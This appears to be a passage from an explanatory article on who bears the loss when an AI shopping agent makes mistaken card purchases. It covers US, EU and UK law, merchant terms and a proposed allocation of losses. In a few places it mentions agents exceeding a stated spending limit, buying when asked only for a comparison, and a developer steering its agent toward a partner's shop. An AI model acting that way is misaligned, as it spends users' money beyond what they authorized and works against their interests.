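If a purchase counts as unauthorized use, the user may owe nothing. Under another comment, an issuer can't charge even the $50 when someone without authority orders over the internet using only the details printed on the card. The claim could still fail if the user benefited from the purchase, as they would by keeping the headphones and wearing them. Anyone who plans to dispute the purchase should therefore leave the box closed and offer to send it back.

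The issuer must investigate reasonably before it makes the cardholder pay. The CFPB's examples include comparing the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending and checking where the goods went and where the cardholder normally shops. These steps can expose a thief, but they will often be misleading when an agent made the purchase, because headphones delivered to the user's home from the user's usual shop look like something the user bought. A record of the user's instructions to the agent would be much better evidence, so it is worth saving. Kiplinger advises users to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, revoke the agent's access and take screenshots of the transactions.

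### Debit cards

Regulation E, the rule for debit cards, protects the user less. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorized if another person makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" when such a person exceeds the authority given.

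Lawyers disagree about how firmly this covers AI agents. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law-firm alert, reads Regulation E as presuming that a transfer is authorized once the consumer has given an agent the credentials, even if the agent does something the consumer didn't intend. For credit cards, it says only that apparent authority "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds what the consumer intended. Chargeflow (2026), which handles payment disputes for merchants, notes that Regulation E doesn't settle whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds.

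The user is in a better position if a criminal obtained the card details. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) explains that a consumer who gives out account information because of fraud has not "furnished" access to the account, and that a bank can't hold the consumer's negligence against them. Suppose a user's agent pays a fake shop $89 for headphones, and the shop later uses the same debit card for a $400 purchase. The $400 purchase is probably an unauthorized transfer, but the $89 payment is harder to classify because the user's own agent made it.

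When a debit payment counts as unauthorized, the statute on GovInfo normally limits the customer's liability to $50. The limit can rise to $500 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card late, and there may be no limit on further losses after long delays.

Telling the bank that an agent no longer has permission should protect the user from then on. Replacing the card is safer, though, because the bank may not be able to tell which payments the agent made.

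### When the shop sends the wrong thing

A credit cardholder can also dispute a "billing error", even if nobody misused the card. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, billing errors include goods that never arrive, differ from what the parties agreed, or come in the wrong quantity, but not complaints about the quality of goods the customer has accepted.

The user must send the issuer a written notice that arrives within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer must then resolve the dispute within two full billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Until then the user can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report it as overdue. The user doesn't need to complain to the shop first.

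But "agreed" refers to the agreement with the shop, which the agent made and which didn't include the user's instruction to the agent. If the listing described the headphones as wireless and a wired pair arrives, the shop has sent the wrong item and the user has a strong case. If the listing described them as wired and the agent overlooked it, the shop has delivered what it promised.

If a shop fails to resolve a dispute, Regulation Z also lets the cardholder raise against the card issuer most of the complaints they could raise against the shop, and withhold the unpaid part of the price. The purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an internet purchase took place. A user who has already paid the card bill has nothing left to withhold. A more important limit for agent mistakes is that the cardholder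 can only raise complaints they already had against the shop. If the shop did nothing wrong, the issuer can reject the complaint on the same grounds.

### Is the order a binding contract?

State contract law largely determines whether the user can cancel the order. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, software can form a contract for its user even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. The Act dates from 1999, but its broad definition of an "electronic agent" probably covers AI shopping agents.

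UETA's official comments say that the intention needed for a contract comes from "the programing and use of the machine". With older software, the same person or company often did both. But an AI company programs a shopping agent and a customer uses it, and the two may want different things. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that makes its agent favour a partner's shop even when another offers better value. It doubts that this alone would shift liability to the developer, but thinks larger conflicts of interest could raise harder questions.

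Section 10 of the Act lets people undo some mistakes, but writers disagree about whether it covers mistakes made by an agent. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), it lets a user reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view and adds that companies can't remove this right through their terms.

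The text of the Act is narrower. An individual can escape the effect of an error only if all of the following are true:

- The individual made the error while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent.
- That agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- The individual promptly reports the error and says that they did not intend to be bound.
- The individual takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or follows the seller's instructions to destroy them.
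- The individual has not used the goods or benefited from them.

An official comment confirms that this covers only human error. Under the comment, a mistake by the electronic agent is a "system error" governed by other rules, chiefly the general law of mistake. Official comments don't bind courts, but this one fits the wording of the Act. The broader reading would therefore be hard to apply to the most common case, in which the user gives a clear instruction and their own agent carries it out wrongly.

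The section could help someone who uses a shop's own assistant, because that assistant is the other party's electronic agent. If the user types "2" when they mean "1" and the assistant orders immediately, the user may be able to cancel. If the assistant shows a confirmation screen first, the user can't cancel under this section. This gives companies a legal reason to keep approval prompts, whether or not people read them.

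Under the general law of mistake, a buyer who was the only one mistaken can usually cancel only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A shop has no reason to suspect that someone buying $129 wired headphones wanted wireless ones. It might have reason to suspect a mistake if an identical order arrived a minute after the first. The mistake would be even easier to spot in Proskauer's example, in which an agent asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food orders 101 two-packs.

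Even if an order is binding, the user and the shop can still disagree about its terms. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks whether an agent's click binds the user to a shop's arbitration clause and warranty limits. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* says shops may have to make sure that customers understand return and cancellation terms. It is unclear whether showing those terms to an agent is enough.

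### No ruling yet

It is unclear whether any US court has decided who pays for an AI agent's mistaken card purchase. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Reuters event on 25 September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, which suggests he thinks existing consumer law already applies, but his remarks don't create a rule.

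Several of the banks that warned about agent fraud in September say users may be responsible for the charges if they authorized an AI to buy something and it misunderstood, according to the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL. Banks handle these disputes first, so their view will affect many users long before a court hears a case. They also have a financial interest in this view, since they could otherwise bear some of the losses.

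### The four headphones orders

| Failure | US credit-card dispute | Return to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, $129 | Weak if the listing described a wired pair, strong if it described a wireless one | Usually possible, perhaps minus postage |
| Overspend, $171 | Weak if the checkout showed $171, better for anything charged above the total shown | Usually possible, but the shop may keep the shipping fee |
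| Duplicate, $278 | Weak if the agent placed two orders, strong if the shop charged twice for one | The user can usually send back the second pair |
| No order, $139 | The best argument for unauthorized use, but untested | Usually possible |

For all four, a return is the better first step, because the shop doesn't need to decide who was at fault. US law gives online shoppers no general right to return goods that match their description, so whether they can return them depends on the shop's policy.

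Keeping part of an order can cost less than returning all of it. Suppose the $171 order includes $10 for shipping and $12 for the warranty, and return postage costs $8. If the shop doesn't refund shipping, a user who returns everything loses $18, while a user who cancels the warranty and keeps the headphones pays $10 more than their listed price.

Three of the most serious reported cases involved purchases that couldn't be returned: the eggs, the non-refundable Airbnb booking and the speaking slot in Davos. The unsettled legal questions matter most for purchases like these.

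A user who disputes a charge should describe it accurately. It is false to report an agent's duplicate order as theft, even if that may be quicker than explaining what the agent did. The shop can probably disprove the claim with the account login and the delivery address.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day, although the payer may have to cover up to €50 of some losses, such as those from a stolen card. The United Kingdom kept similar rules when it left the EU, with a £35 limit.

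The directive also requires strong customer authentication for many online payments. The payer must prove their identity in two different ways, for example with their phone and a fingerprint, and approve a specific amount and payee. If a user approves €149 and the total rises to €171, the shop needs a new approval. The check doesn't cover the product, so a user who approves €129 for a wired pair has still consented to the payment.

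Some payments don't need fresh authentication, including certain small ones and many that a merchant collects under an earlier agreement. If the merchant initiates a payment, the payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund, provided the original authorization didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This could help a user whose agent has a standing arrangement with a shop. But if the agent initiates the payment for the user, the shop or the bank might argue that the refund right doesn't apply.

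European shoppers have a much simpler remedy for most goods. In the EU and the UK, a consumer who buys online from a business can usually cancel the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, though the consumer may have to pay the return postage. This right applies whether the agent or the user made the mistake, and it should cover all four headphones orders. Exceptions include perishable food and accommodation for specific dates, so it would not have covered the eggs or Muse's hotel booking.

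The European Parliament and EU member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation to replace the EU's current payment rules. Its main provisions apply only after a transition period. The agreement concentrates on fraud, including refunds for customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, rather than on mistakes such as an agent buying the wrong headphones.

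Fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale, according to Downes's article for the consumer group Which?, *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*. In March 2026 guidance on AI agents and consumer law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says a retailer is responsible for what its agent tells customers, even if another company designed the agent. A breach of consumer law can cost the retailer up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

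The CMA's guidance covers agents that retailers use, so it doesn't settle who pays when a shopper's own agent makes a mistake. A shop is responsible if its chatbot describes wired headphones as wireless, but the guidance gives the shopper no claim against the shop if ChatGPT misreads an accurate listing. Downes also reports that responsibility is less clear when an AI platform sends someone to a fraudulent retailer.

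British credit cards carry an extra protection called Section 75, which makes the card company jointly responsible with the seller for many purchases that cost between £100 and £30,000. It is not yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback would cover purchases made within an AI platform. Even if Section 75 applies, the buyer can claim only if the seller broke the contract or misdescribed the goods, so the buyer would have no claim if the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

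### What the companies' terms offer

Target changed its terms on 22 March 2026, before the launch of a shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that if a customer authorizes the agent to act for them, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Customers are responsible for reviewing what the agent does, and Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as they intend. A Target spokesperson told Business Insider that its standard returns policy still applies. Walmart also warns customers to check purchases made with its assistant, because the assistant can misunderstand what customers say.

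Target's clause is an agreement between the shop and the customer, so it can't raise the limit that Regulation Z places on what a cardholder owes the bank for unauthorized use. But the shop could send the clause to the bank as evidence that the customer authorized the agent, which would often defeat a claim of unauthorized use. The clause also shouldn't stop a customer from disputing a wired pair that Target itself described as wireless.

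Meta and Link, Stripe's wallet, likewise hold users responsible for what an agent buys. Proskauer found that early makers of AI devices went further and wrote terms that require users to compensate the company for claims arising from the device's use. A court may refuse to enforce a term that is extremely one-sided, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks terms that put all responsibility on the user could be unenforceable for this reason. But a user who has lost $139 is unlikely to go to court to challenge the terms.

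American Express is the main exception. Kiplinger describes it as the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect AI purchases, but doesn't set out the conditions. If the protection is limited to agents that the company has approved, for example, it would not help a user whose unapproved browser agent pays with a card saved at a shop. Cardholders should therefore check which agents and mistakes it covers before relying on it.

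Card networks also have chargeback rules, which determine when the issuing bank can pass a loss back to the merchant. It is unclear whether Visa or Mastercard has adopted dispute rules specifically for agent purchases. Without such rules, the bank has to fit an agent's mistake into categories designed for theft, processing errors and undelivered goods.

### Who should bear the loss?

The argument for leaving the loss with the user is that the user chose the agent, decided what it could spend and wrote the request. Someone who asks for "good headphones" and dislikes the result has little to complain about. If somebody else always paid, users would have less reason to set limits or read approval prompts. But users can't inspect or correct the model, and even a careful user who clearly asks for wireless headphones can receive a wired pair.

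A human assistant who exceeded their instructions could also owe the employer compensation. An AI agent can't, because, as Proskauer points out, it is not a legal person. The user can seek compensation only from the company that provides the agent, and that company's terms usually exclude such claims. Treating an AI agent like a family member who borrowed a card therefore makes the user responsible for the charge, with no family member who could repay them.

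Agent providers are in the best position to reduce mistakes. They can change the model, require a check of the final total and keep a record of each request. They can also spread the cost of mistakes across all orders. If one order in 200 goes wrong and putting it right costs $20 on average, full compensation would cost 10 cents per order. The real figures could be much higher, and users who regret a purchase might blame the agent. A provider would also need to cap compensation for cases like the $30,000 speaking slot. An open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer may have no company to pay for its mistakes.

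Merchants control the accuracy of their listings, and they can resell returned goods and detect many duplicate orders. But they cannot tell that an ordinary order for a wired pair is a mistake. Total Retail expects more chargebacks that merchants find hard to contest, and predicts that some merchants will respond by blocking agents. That would leave users with fewer shops.

Banks already know how to handle disputes, and it is easier for a customer to call the bank than to work out which of four companies made the mistake. But if the bank covers the losses, it will probably recover them through fees that people who never use agents also pay.

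The most reasonable approach is for the bank to refund clear mistakes first and then recover the money from whoever could have prevented them. UETA already has a similar rule. When two parties have agreed on a procedure to catch errors and only one follows it, that party can escape the result of an error the other would have caught by following it. In the headphones case, the shop would pay if it had described a wired pair as wireless. The provider would pay if the agent misread an accurate listing, exceeded a stated limit or bought when the user had asked only for a comparison. Who pays for the duplicate would depend on whether the shop offered a safe way to retry an order and whether the agent used it.

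This would work only if the bank could see what the user asked for, and the AI company usually holds that record. A signed mandate would help when one exists. For other purchases, the AI company could be required to produce the original request before the dispute deadline, or pay.
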